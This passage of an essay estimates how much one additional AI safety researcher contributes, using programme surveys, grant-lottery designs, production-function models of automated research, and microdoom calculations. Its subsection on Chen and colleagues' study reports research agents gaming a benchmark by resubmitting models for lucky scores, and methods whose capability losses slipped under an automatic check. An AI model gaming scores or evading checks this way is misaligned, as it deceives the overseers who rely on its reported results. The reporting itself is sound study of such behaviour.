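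Readers also objected to the baselines. One asked how a single scientist could produce 84 quality-adjusted years in one year. The modellers replied that they had assumed someone with ten times the average ability working on a topic ten times as relevant, which gives 100 before small deductions. Another reader searched the published code for the tenfold ability multiplier and found only values of 1.

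The comparison with the baselines is also uneven, because it includes the benefits of a workshop or social throughout the participants' careers but the benefits of funding a scientist or doctoral student only while the funding lasts. A student who spends five years on trojans would probably keep working on something related afterwards.

The definitions alone can change a result several times over. In the discussion of Holton and Yagudin's assessment, a first attempt to convert AI Safety Camp's results gave 333 QARYs per million dollars, assuming that each added researcher was worth ten QARYs. With no new data about the camp, applying the 20% discount and leaving out the half of recruits assumed to become engineers cut this to about 75. If the recruits take three years to start, it falls to about 38.

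### What alumni say they would have done

Most programmes estimate their effect by asking participants. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, examined 17 programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026) and found none that had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only one gave a full cost per outcome.

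MATS publishes more evaluation data than most training programmes. In 2024 it surveyed people from its first four programmes. Of the 72 who replied (46%), 78% were working on alignment, either in a job or independently. The share among everyone surveyed could be anywhere from 36%, if none of those who didn't reply were doing such work, to 90%, if all of them were.

The survey also asked what would have happened without MATS. Again, 78% answered that one of their publications "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened. This figure is hard to use because it combines the two answers, and someone who says "possibly" may think it quite unlikely that MATS made the difference. A tenth said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

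Thomas-Walters also pointed out that 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. She argued that people this motivated are the most likely to have found their way into alignment research anyway, so MATS's results may partly reflect whom it selects. This is reasonable, but someone willing to work unpaid might still have taken a year longer to find a mentor without the programme.

A 2025 survey of MATS alumni received 123 replies, and MATS treats the results as an upper bound because successful alumni were more likely to answer. The published figures are also inconsistent, with 83% to 100% of each cohort's respondents at AI safety organisations in the table but "50–80%+" in the text. When asked how MATS had helped, 32 people mentioned better skills, 30 a stronger CV and 24 professional connections. Better skills probably add to what the field achieves, but a stronger CV may only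 change which applicant gets a job.

ARENA, a London course in machine-learning skills for safety work, has an unusually clear estimate of the time it saves. The 26 people who finished in summer 2026 estimated that learning the material alone would have taken an average of about 9.6 weeks, compared with five weeks on the course. By their estimates, the course saved them about 120 weeks in total, or 2.3 person-years. For the course earlier that year, the estimate was 9.4 weeks alone, compared with four weeks of teaching.

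ARENA's job figures show why placement counts mislead. Six of the summer participants had full-time safety jobs lined up, but ARENA notes that all six had received or accepted their offers before the course began. Six more were in hiring processes, two of which came about through the course. Anyone who checked only where participants worked a few months later would credit ARENA with all of them. But an estimate of weeks saved misses the main benefit one participant reported, which was the structure and motivation to learn the material at all.

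A placement adds to the field only if the employer would not otherwise have found someone equally good. Even perfect answers from alumni would not show this, and Thomas-Walters found no programme that had published evidence on it. She cites Weronika Żurek's estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026. That is at least three times the 604 technical staff in the 2025 headcount, so many junior posts will probably have other trained applicants.

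### Near misses and lotteries

Grant-makers in other sciences can better estimate what would have happened without a grant by comparing applicants who scored just above the funding cutoff with those who scored just below it. The two groups are nearly the same, so a difference in what they go on to do is probably due to the grant.

Jacob and Lefgren (2011) used this idea in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* to study two decades of applications to the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. Winning a standard grant, worth about $1.7 million, led to only one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%, probably because many unsuccessful applicants found other funding and carried on. The study therefore compares this grant with the applicants' next-best option. Research with no funding at all would have looked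 much worse.

They separately studied postdoctoral fellowships, which are closer to a programme like MATS. A fellowship also led to about one extra publication in five years, but for these younger researchers this was a 20% increase.

Rejection can also discourage people. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) studied early-career grants in the Netherlands. Applicants just above the funding threshold received more than twice as much research funding over the next eight years as those just below it, partly because the rejected applicants applied for fewer grants afterwards. If rejection discourages AI safety applicants in the same way, comparing accepted and rejected applicants will combine the programme's benefit to the first group with its harm to the second.

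Thomas-Walters proposes a similar study of AI safety programmes. The programmes already have application scores and contact details, and researchers could find out from public profiles who was working full time on safety 18 months later. Most programmes are too small to study alone, so she suggests pooling them.

Selection seems noisy enough for this to work. According to MATS (2026), information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. A coding test helped predict who got in, but not how mentors rated them afterwards. For its summer 2026 programme, MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 more applicants on a waiting list, who would be a natural comparison group. However, MATS doesn't have a single cut-off score, because each mentor ranks applicants separately.

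A lottery would be more reliable, because the two groups would differ only by chance. Suppose a programme picks 60 borderline applicants whom it can't confidently rank and draws lots for 30 places. Eighteen months later, 70% of those admitted work on safety, compared with 50% of the rest. Each place added 0.2 of a researcher on average, though the programme could advertise a placement rate of 70%.

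With 30 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference would be about 24 percentage points, so it could be due to chance. The programme would need about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size, which means running the lottery three times or sharing it with other programmes. It would also help to follow up later, because if 70% of the rejected applicants were working on safety after three years, the programme would have brought people in sooner without adding anyone permanently.

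Ryan Kidd of MATS opposed a lottery in the comments on Thomas-Walters's article. He argued that mentors volunteer their time and want to choose the best applicants, that a weaker cohort could be a serious loss with perhaps only a few years left before AGI, and that results would take 6 to 18 months. These are reasonable objections to randomising places with the best mentors, but they don't apply to looking up what happened to past applicants.

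A person who runs a different programme, ML4Good, made the more basic objection that the best three of 15 participants often matter more than the other 12 combined, and that a study of borderline applicants does not measure the effect on them. Thomas-Walters, replying to another reader who made a similar point, argued that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Either could be right, since someone certain to enter the field may still do far better work after meeting the right mentor. But borderline applicants are the ones who matter to a funder deciding whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60.

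Rejected applicants also find other training. In *My MATS 11.0 Application Experience*, a successful applicant describes being rejected by two other fellowships and by eight of the nine MATS research streams they applied to. A study of either of those fellowships would count this person as a rejected applicant who did well anyway. The study would correctly show that one fellowship made little difference to this person, but it would greatly understate what would be lost if all such programmes closed.

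### Recruiting as a multiplier

Recruiters often argue that their work has a multiplier effect, because one person can bring many others into the field. Suppose organisers and mentors spend two researcher-years on a programme that adds eight researchers, about the number Holton and Yagudin's preferred rate implies for 100 participants. If the deadline is five years away and the recruits start after a year, they do 32 researcher-years of work by then, 16 times what the organisers and mentors would have done in the time they spent on the programme.

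That multiple shrinks quickly if the recruits would have joined later anyway:

| What the recruits would otherwise have done | Researcher-years added | Multiple of the time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Never joined | 32 | 16 |
| Joined two years later | 16 | 8 |
| Joined one year later | 8 | 4 |
| Joined three months later | 2 | 1 |

Bringing someone in a year earlier adds one year of work, however long they stay. MATS, commenting on Holton and Yagudin's assessment, said that a large part of its impact comes from speeding up the entry of people who might have joined the field anyway. The lower rows are therefore more realistic for a selective programme whose applicants are already committed, while the top row might fit a camp that reaches people who have never considered safety research.

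The multiple also depends on whether there are jobs for the recruits. If one more applicant creates half a job on average, every figure in the table halves, and bringing in eight people three months early is worth less than the time it took. Recruits may recruit others, which would raise the multiple only if the field has enough supervisors and money for them too.

Some recruits end up working to make AI more capable. In the 2024 survey, one of MATS's 72 respondents was doing such work, as were two people who replied too late to be included. The share could be higher among those who never replied. ARENA prefers applicants who are likely to pursue safety, but acknowledges that the skills it teaches apply equally to general AI development.

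Programme participants who go into capabilities work probably do little harm on average. On the earlier illustrative figures for delaying the deadline, about 18 average capabilities recruits would cancel out one safety researcher. But the average may be misleading, because someone who makes a major breakthrough or starts a new AI company could do more damage than hundreds of ordinary engineers. A programme is responsible for this harm only if the person would not have done the same work anyway, so a study of near misses should record who went into capabilities work as well as who went into safety.

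## What automated research does to the value of a human researcher

The calculations so far assume that people do all the research. AI systems now do some of it, which could either reduce or increase what the engineer with the job offer adds. If AI can do her whole job, it competes with her as a crowd of extra applicants would, but if it can do only part of the job, people who can do the rest become more valuable.

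### When machine labour grows tenfold

Economists describe both possibilities with one formula, the constant-elasticity production function. With equal weights on human labour H and machine labour M, total research effort is

R = (0.5 × H^ρ + 0.5 × M^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The substitution parameter ρ sets how easily one kind of labour replaces the other. When ρ is 1, they are perfect substitutes. When it is −1, they are strong complements, so plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of the other.

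The human share of marginal value is the percentage by which R rises when human labour rises by 1%. It equals H^ρ / (H^ρ + M^ρ). Suppose human labour (H) and machine labour (M) both start at 1, and M then grows to 10.

| Case | Total effort | Added per extra unit of human labour | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the growth | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After, strong complements (ρ = −1) | 1.8 | 1.65 | 0.91 |
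| After, perfect substitutes (ρ = 1) | 5.5 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

With perfect substitutes, a person produces exactly as much as before. But under logarithmic returns, the benefit depends on the percentage she adds to the total, which is now 5.5 times as large. In a field of 1,000 people, one more raises human labour by 0.1% and total effort by 0.1% times the human share. Before the growth, that adds 0.05% to total effort. Afterwards, it adds 0.091% if the human share has risen to about 91%, which makes one more person worth nearly twice as much. If the share has fallen to about 9%, it adds 0.009%, and one more person is worth less than a fifth as much as before.

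Nobody has measured ρ for AI safety. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models research that makes AI more capable, treating it as a large set of tasks, only some of which AI can do. The baseline value in that model is equivalent to a ρ of about −0.64, and its whole range has the tasks as complements. But the weights on human and machine labour change as AI learns to do more tasks. If AI labour amounts to ten times human labour, the model implies these shares:

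| Tasks AI can do | Human share |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.81 |
| 70% | 0.52 |
| 80% | 0.31 |
| 91% or more | 0.09 |

When AI can do half the tasks, unlimited AI labour raises output to at most 5.9 times what people would produce alone. When it can do more than 91% of them, so little human-only work is left that people also do tasks AI can do, and human and AI labour add together.

The change from one case to the other could be fast. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that AI completes with a 50% success rate. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of this horizon lets AI do about 60% of the remaining human-only work. Two doublings would therefore take AI from 50% of tasks to 92%, which would take about nine months at the average rate since 2023. At the low end of Tadepalli's range for the 60% estimate, it would take closer to two years.

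This assumes that only the length of a task stops AI from doing it. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) allow that AI may get better at AI research benchmarks without improving as much at broader work. Their rough calculation suggests that AI's contribution to AI research isn't yet strong enough to cause a self-sustaining acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger.

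### Alignment problems that come with a score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could mitigate ten kinds of model misbehaviour, such as deceiving users or revealing private information. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, made by Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work.

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a way to retrain a small open model, write the code, train the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and receive a score based on three to five safety benchmarks. It could also read the other agents' results. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

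For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours devising a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running the five agents for that long costs roughly $130 at about $4 an hour each, excluding GPU time, compared with up to $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours.

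Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' winning method was the best of about 150, while there were roughly four human ideas for each failure. Even if every method were equally good and the scores differed only by chance, the best of 150 would typically score about 1.6 standard deviations higher than the best of four.

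Chen and colleagues also started 30 new runs from the human ideas, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. This result may matter more to the engineer, since advice about methods seems to have added nothing. But people had already chosen the failures and checked the benchmarks, and every run could draw on a survey of published research. Chen and colleagues suggest that people build benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

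The agents also needed supervision. About 2.4% of their 1,601 methods involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. According to the version on Anthropic's website, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the reported methods also made models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These methods passed the automatic check for lost abilities because it could only detect drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

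### Research questions without a score

Most research has no benchmark for measuring whether it succeeded. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data a model receives have changed. The agents, again running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of AI usage for each question and access to GPUs. The researchers who wrote the submissions then graded the agents' results, acting as conference reviewers.

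They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Yet the agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with almost no technical help. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

The agents lacked judgement. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own, but the agents abandoned them after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers raised many of the criticisms that the human graders later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Both agents finished with more than half of their AI-usage budget unspent.

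Two papers are a small sample, and the graders, who had their own preferred answers, knew that AI had written the results. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when given one of the same questions. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, which may do better.

The most obvious explanation for the difference between the two experiments is that only one gave the agent a score. An agent that gets a reliable score every half-hour doesn't need much judgement about when to give up on an idea. Task length could also explain some of the difference, because the original authors had worked on their questions for months. If length is the main obstacle, the time-horizon trend implies agents will soon overcome it. If judgement is a separate obstacle, people could keep a large share of the marginal value for much longer.

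### Researchers who use AI tools

Most researchers use AI as a tool rather than handing it a whole project. The best-known measurement of how much this helps is now mainly of historical interest. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) was a trial in which 16 programmers did 246 tasks, with AI tools randomly allowed or forbidden for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers thought it had cut their time by 20%.

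METR's February 2026 follow-up covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial were now about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits were 4% faster, but both 95% intervals included zero. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

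A survey of 349 technical workers, also by METR (2026), gives much higher figures. The typical respondent in early 2026 claimed that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. METR's own staff, who know how badly people in the first trial misjudged AI's effect, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, midway through the period in which Becker and colleagues found a slowdown in a different group of people.

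Even if AI truly doubled everyone's output, one more researcher would not be twice as valuable. The engineer would produce twice as much in a field that also produced twice as much, so her share of its current work would stay the same. She would become more valuable only if she used AI better than her colleagues did, or if AI left a bottleneck that she could relieve.

### Checking as a bottleneck

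Checking is one such bottleneck. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out to double their output with AI. Pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review, rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold.

| Type of review | Share of requests before | Share of requests after |
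|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated review | 19% | 84% |

On these figures, the number of requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't increase, which is some evidence that quality held up. But He and colleagues note that this measure misses many defects, and that the company was an unusually favourable case. A mistaken conclusion about whether a model is safe may also be much harder to notice than faulty code.

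Automated reviewers can take over some of the checking. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged human and AI reviews of papers from Nature journals. About 82% of the points that only AI reviewers raised were correct. But AI reviewers repeated one another's criticisms about 21% of the time, compared with 3% for human reviewers, and a panel of three AI reviewers raised only about half of the specific criticisms that the human panel raised. So a second or third AI reviewer adds less than the first, and people still find problems that AI misses.

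Suppose, for illustration, that AI agents produce 100 results a week and each of a team's ten researchers can properly check four of them. The team then has 40 results a week it can rely on. An eleventh researcher who checks results would raise this to 44, but one who sets up agents to produce another 50 results would add nothing, because the team already has more results than it can check.

The experiments suggest that people are needed most to choose which failures matter, build tests for them, decide when evidence is good enough, and supervise agents that may cheat. Running experiments, searching the literature and tuning a method against a benchmark are becoming easier to automate. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples and takes the low-hanging ones. In research, the low-hanging apples are often the tasks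 juniors learn from. This fits employers' expectation that AI will take over much of the work of people who run experiments. If nobody pays juniors to do that work, the field will need another way to train the people who check it.

### Computing power limits both kinds of labour

AI agents need computing power to run, and so do the experiments that people and agents design. Whitfill and Wu (2025) asked in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* whether more researchers can make up for less computing power. They studied how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and computing power between 2014 and 2024 as relative prices changed.

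How much extra researchers add depends on what computing power they need. In a model where any computing power is useful, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power was 2.58, so researchers can replace computing power fairly easily. In a model where they need experiments nearly as large as the newest AI models, the elasticity was about zero, so they can't replace it. If computing power stays fixed and the two inputs have equal weights, doubling the number of researchers, whether people or machines, would raise output by 47% in the first case and not at all in the second.

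The data are too limited to show which model is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training its models.

In safety research, the value of a human researcher depends heavily on the type of experiment. Testing 150 methods for half an hour each, as Chen and colleagues' agents did, takes 75 GPU-hours. If a failure appeared only after a model had run for three days, 150 tests would take at least 10,800 GPU-hours. A researcher who could tell in advance which ten tests were worth running would then save 93% of that GPU time, while one who simply had more ideas would add little.

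But computing power isn't always the limit. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had plenty left when they stopped. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* raises another possible limit, the number of AI researchers a single project can use productively at once. If agents can't divide a project among themselves, ten times as many agents will produce much less than ten times the research. Funders may then need more people rather than more machines. According to *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, the harder it is to replace scientists with computing power, the more it may make sense to invest in scientists.

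### Work now, or prepare to direct machines

One possible conclusion is that people should do safety research now, before AI makes their work nearly worthless. The opposite conclusion is that they should prepare to direct automated research, because an hour of good human judgement will achieve far more when thousands of agents can act on it.

The table uses the production function to show what a year of human work is worth after the tenfold growth in machine labour, relative to a year of work before it. It assumes that both years come before a known deadline and that only the final research stock matters.

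| | Strong complements | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| No crowding (λ = 1) | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| Crowding (λ = 0.5) | 2.5 | 0.43 |

Perfect substitution lowers the value of earlier and later work equally, so it gives no reason to hurry on its own. Crowding could give one, because it cuts the value of the later year to 0.43. AI may also become able to do almost every task, after which further human research would hardly matter. That would amount to an early deadline, so this reason to work now is only as strong as the forecasts behind it.

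The case for preparing to direct automated research is strong if people and machines remain complements for several years. But in Tadepalli's model, the human share is high while AI can do half the tasks and collapses once AI can do nine-tenths of them. Someone who trains for three years could finish after the skill's value has peaked. Learning to direct agents in a job that already uses them is safer.

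A researcher's value also depends on the type of work she does. An engineer who spends this year tuning a method against an existing benchmark is doing what agents can already do for a few dollars an hour. If she instead builds a reliable test for a dangerous behaviour that nobody can yet measure, agents can search for a remedy as soon as she finishes. Agents like those in Chen and colleagues' study need such a test because it gives them a score to improve.

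## Published estimates and a worked calculation

Published estimates of what one more AI safety researcher achieves differ by a factor of thousands. Much of the gap comes from different views about how dangerous AI is, but some comes from arithmetic, including using the average researcher's contribution where the marginal one is needed.

### From 49 microdooms to 16

A microdoom is a one-in-a-million change in the probability of an existential catastrophe. In 2023, a forum post estimated that one more career in AI safety averts 49 of them. Its author assumed that the field had 350 people, that its ideal size was 100,000, and that a field of that size would lower the risk by 20 percentage points. With logarithmic returns, N people lower the risk by

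0.2 × ln N / ln 100,000.

The next person's contribution is the slope of this curve, 0.2 / (N × ln 100,000). With 350 people, that is 49.6 microdooms, which matches the published figure apart from rounding. It falls to about 16 with the 1,100 people in the 2025 headcount, and to about 6 with 3,000.

The formula uses the number of people in the field at one moment, as if nobody else would join before the deadline. It also implies that the first 350 people had already achieved just over half of what 100,000 could, which is hard to believe of such a young field.

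The same post's second model assumes that the 350 people lower the risk by 10 percentage points and that a tenth of them account for 90% of this reduction. The median person then averts 31 microdooms, and someone at the 90th percentile averts 269. The mean is 286, which is 10 percentage points divided by 350 people. In the logarithmic model, those 350 people also lower the risk by about 10 points, but the next person adds only a sixth of the average. The second model therefore shows how unequal researchers' contributions might be, but not how much the field would lose if one of them left.

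### Totals divided by headcount

Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, found only one earlier attempt at this calculation, by Jordan Taylor in 2022. Taylor gave the field a 10% chance of averting disaster in scenarios where AI would otherwise be misaligned and safety work could matter, then divided that by the number of people expected to be in the field.

A reader replied that this overstated what one more person adds, because 500 people would surely have much more than half the chance that 1,000 would. Suppose the field grew from 1 person to 1,024, and each of those ten doublings contributed one percentage point of the 10%. The average contribution would be 98 microdooms per person, but the next person would add 14. The reader suggested assuming that each doubling of total effort removes a fixed share of the risk, perhaps 5% to 10%. Taylor accepted the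 point and added a correction to the spreadsheet.

Taylor also argued that newcomers who don't know how good they will be should expect to be as productive as the mean researcher, not the median one. That is reasonable, but the reader's objection applies even to someone of mean ability.

The more recent *Estimates of the Expected Utility Gain of AI Safety Research* also divides the field's effect among its researchers. It assumes the field has a 50% chance of lowering extinction risk by 5%, and with 2,500 researchers it gets about a million years of human life saved per researcher per year of work. Its pessimistic version gives about 40 years, 25,000 times less. When a reader suggested that much safety research doesn't affect extinction risk, the author replied that anyone who thinks only 200 people do worthwhile work can adjust the figure. Dividing by 200 would raise the estimate more than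 tenfold for those 200 but lower it to zero for everyone else, so it wouldn't raise the estimate for a newcomer who doesn't know which group she will be in.

Cotton-Barratt's method avoids this mistake by considering a doubling of the safety community from its size when dangerous systems arrive, so a newcomer isn't credited with what the first few researchers achieved. *How much does work in AI safety help the world?* presents the method as a tool whose users estimate the total risk from AI, the share of bad outcomes that the doubling would avert, and the size of the community at that time. With a 10% risk, a 5% share and 4,000 people, one person averts 0.10 × 0.05 / 4,000, or 1.25 microdooms.

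### Five million dollars a year

Hazem, a first-year university student, was choosing between AI safety and starting a company to donate the profits. The estimate expresses a safety career as the amount someone would have to give to the charities GiveWell recommends to do as much good. These are its main inputs:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Probability of an AI catastrophe | 0.75% |
| Share of that risk removed by each doubling of research | 5% |
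| Working years before AGI | 3.6 |
| Output in those years, in average researcher-years | 1.7 |
| Final research stock, in researcher-years | 15,000 |
| Share of the work nobody else would do | 30% |
| People at stake, including future generations | 90 billion |
| Cost of saving a life by donating | $4,000 |

The output figure comes from a study of Norwegian universities, where the less productive half of researchers produced 15% of the publications, or 0.3 times the average per researcher. Hazem used 0.3 for the first two years of a career and 0.7 for the next two, which gives 2 × 0.3 + 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.72. The 30% is a guess.

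The published result is $13.6 million for the whole career, but the listed inputs give about half that. Adding 1.72 researcher-years to 15,000 is 0.000165 of a doubling. Multiplying this by 5%, 0.75% and 30% gives a reduction of 0.019 microdooms, or about 1,700 lives among 90 billion people. At $4,000 per life, the total is $6.7 million.

The published figure of $5.1 million a year also includes a discount of donations to 74% of their face value, because AI might soon end poverty or kill the people the donations saved. Applying the same steps to $6.7 million gives $2.5 million a year.

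Other figures don't fit together either:

- Hazem writes that the field might lower the risk by as much as 3 percentage points, which is four times the total risk in the table.
- Lowering the 5% to 3% should reduce $5.1 million a year to $3.1 million, but the published figure is $1 million.
- In a comment, Hazem gives the reduction per doubling as 7% instead of 5%. Using 7% would explain the $1 million, if Hazem had also lowered the risk to 0.38% as in the preceding example, but it raises the recomputed total only to $9.4 million.

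The largest error was in the probability of catastrophe. Hazem attributed the 0.75% to Samotsvety, a forecasting group, but a member of the group pointed out that its estimate was 25%. Hazem had also cited a January 2026 forecast of AGI that the group never made. Hazem, who had used an AI model to find sources, couldn't say where the 0.75% came from and warned that other numbers were probably wrong too. Hazem now endorses the estimate only to illustrate what sceptical assumptions imply. Using a 25% risk raises the recomputed figure from $6.7 million to about $220 million.

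The estimates differ less in dollars than in microdooms because they value a microdoom differently. Hazem's inputs give 0.019 microdooms and the 2023 model gives 49.6, about 2,700 times as many. In the 2023 model, each doubling lowers the risk by 32 times as much, and one career is 25 times as large a share of the field. The model also leaves out replaceability, which accounts for the remaining factor of 3.3. It uses a value of $40 million per microdoom, counting only people alive today, while Hazem's inputs use $360 million.

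### A junior researcher who starts in 2027

Suppose the engineer with the job offer is new to research and would start in January 2027. The deadline is five years later, and she works on technical safety until then. Her contribution as a share of the field's total effort is

(5 × q × s + c) / S.

Here q is her productivity compared with an average researcher's, s is the share of her work that the field would lose without her, c is her effect on colleagues in researcher-years, and S is the final research stock. Multiplying the share of S that she adds by 1.44 × b gives the reduction in risk, where b is the reduction from each doubling of the stock.

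| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity, q | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Share not replaced, s | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Effect on colleagues, c | −0.5 | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| Final research stock, S | 50,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Risk reduction per doubling, b (percentage points) | 0.02 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The low column has the largest stock because her work is then a smaller share of the total.

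The low value for productivity matches the less productive half in the Norwegian study. The middle value is close to what Hazem's multipliers give over five years. The high value would fit someone who spends two years as a beginner and then joins the most productive fifth, who published 2.5 times the average.

The **share not replaced** already allows for what the displaced candidate does instead. The middle value is Hazem's guess, and it seems reasonable for a junior post with many good applicants. The high value would fit an employer that hires every applicant who meets its standard.

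**The effect on colleagues** counts only the difference between her and whoever would otherwise have had the job, since he would have needed supervision too. In the low case, she takes a tenth of a colleague's time for five years and the other hire would have taken none. In the high case, she builds tools that save 20 colleagues 0.5% of their time.

If the listed technical staff grows 21% a year, as assumed earlier, the research stock will reach about 10,600 researcher-years by January 2032. The middle value assumes that the true field is about twice as large as the listed staff, and the low column assumes about five times as large. AI agents that can easily replace people could increase the stock further.

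**Risk reduction.** The low value combines a 5% relative reduction per doubling with the 0.38% extinction risk that superforecasters gave in a 2022 tournament. The middle value uses a 10% risk, close to the 9% average in a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The high value combines a 10% reduction with Samotsvety's 25% risk estimate.

With the middle values, her five years add 5 × 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.8 researcher-years, or 0.004% of the field's total effort. This lowers the risk by 0.29 microdooms, which is a chance of about 1 in 3.5 million that she prevents the catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, this is equivalent to saving about 2,300 people alive today. This estimate does not yet subtract the good she would have done in another job.

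The middle result is close to the estimate from Cotton-Barratt's method. That method gave 1.25 microdooms for an average researcher whom nobody would replace, and multiplying this by 0.6 and 0.3 gives 0.23.

Using all the high values gives 22 microdooms. Using all the low ones gives slightly less than zero, because supervising her takes away more from other people's work than her own work adds. Neither extreme is likely, since each would require five separate guesses to be wrong in the same direction.

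### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their middle values.

| Input changed | Share of total effort, parts per million | Microdooms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0.29 |
| Productivity | 18 to 115 | 0.13 to 0.83 |
| Share not replaced | 10 to 100 | 0.07 to 0.72 |
| Effect on colleagues | 20 to 70 | 0.14 to 0.50 |
| Final research stock | 16 to 80 | 0.12 to 0.58 |
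| Risk reduction per doubling | 40 | 0.01 to 1.4 |

The risk reduction per doubling affects the estimate far more than any other input and has the least evidence behind it. Nobody has measured it, and the engineer can't find it out by asking around. Among the inputs she can investigate, replaceability matters most, followed by her own productivity. An employer can often tell her whether it had a second candidate it would have been happy to hire. That answer could change her estimate more than another month of reading forecasts of AI risk, because the risk is the same whichever safety job she takes.

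The deadline affects both how many years she works and the final stock. If it came in January 2029, she would work for only two years, both as a beginner, and would avert about 0.05 microdooms. If it came in January 2037, she would avert 0.27, almost the same as with the 2032 deadline, because the field's growth offsets her extra years. These figures leave out crowding, which would lower the 2032 result by about a third if λ is 0.5.

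### A supervisor and a founder

Now suppose the recruit is an experienced researcher from outside the field. She does as much research as an average safety researcher and also supervises five juniors. Each junior produces 0.6 researcher-years a year with her help and would otherwise have produced 0.2, partly because some would have had no post. Her contribution is therefore 1.0 + 5 × 0.4 = 3.0 researcher-years a year. If there is an even chance that the employer would have found someone equally good, she adds an expected 7.5 researcher-years over five years, or 2.7 microdooms, about nine times as much as the junior.

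The result depends heavily on what the juniors would have done without her. If each would have produced 0.5 under someone else, her contribution halves. And if she already leads a similar safety team elsewhere, changing employers may add nothing.

The four-person organisation in the earlier example added 1.8 researcher-years a year, after subtracting what its staff and grant would otherwise have produced, or 9.0 over five years. If half of such organisations fail after a year without producing anything, and each failure loses the field 1.9 researcher-years of other work, a founder adds 0.5 × 9.0 − 0.5 × 1.9 = 3.55 researcher-years on average, or 1.3 microdooms. If someone else would have started a similar organisation two years later, this falls to 0.3 microdooms, about the same as the junior.

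### Estimates built on guesses

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argued in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) that people shouldn't act directly on calculations like these, even when the guesses are as likely to be too low as too high. He argued that they should combine an estimate with a prior, which is what they would have believed before seeing it. The rougher the estimate, the closer the answer should stay to the prior.

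A beer-review site does something similar. It gives every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score of 3.66, so a beer with three five-star reviews scores 3.97 and one with a hundred five-star reviews scores 4.88.

If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow bell curves, the adjusted value is the average of the two, each weighted by one over its variance. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An estimate of X whose error has a standard deviation of X then becomes

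X / (X² + 1).

An estimate of 1 becomes 0.5, an estimate of 10 becomes 0.1, and an estimate of 100 becomes 0.01. Once estimates are large enough, larger ones count for less. This gives Karnofsky a reason to ignore a stranger who demands $10 under threat of enormous harm.

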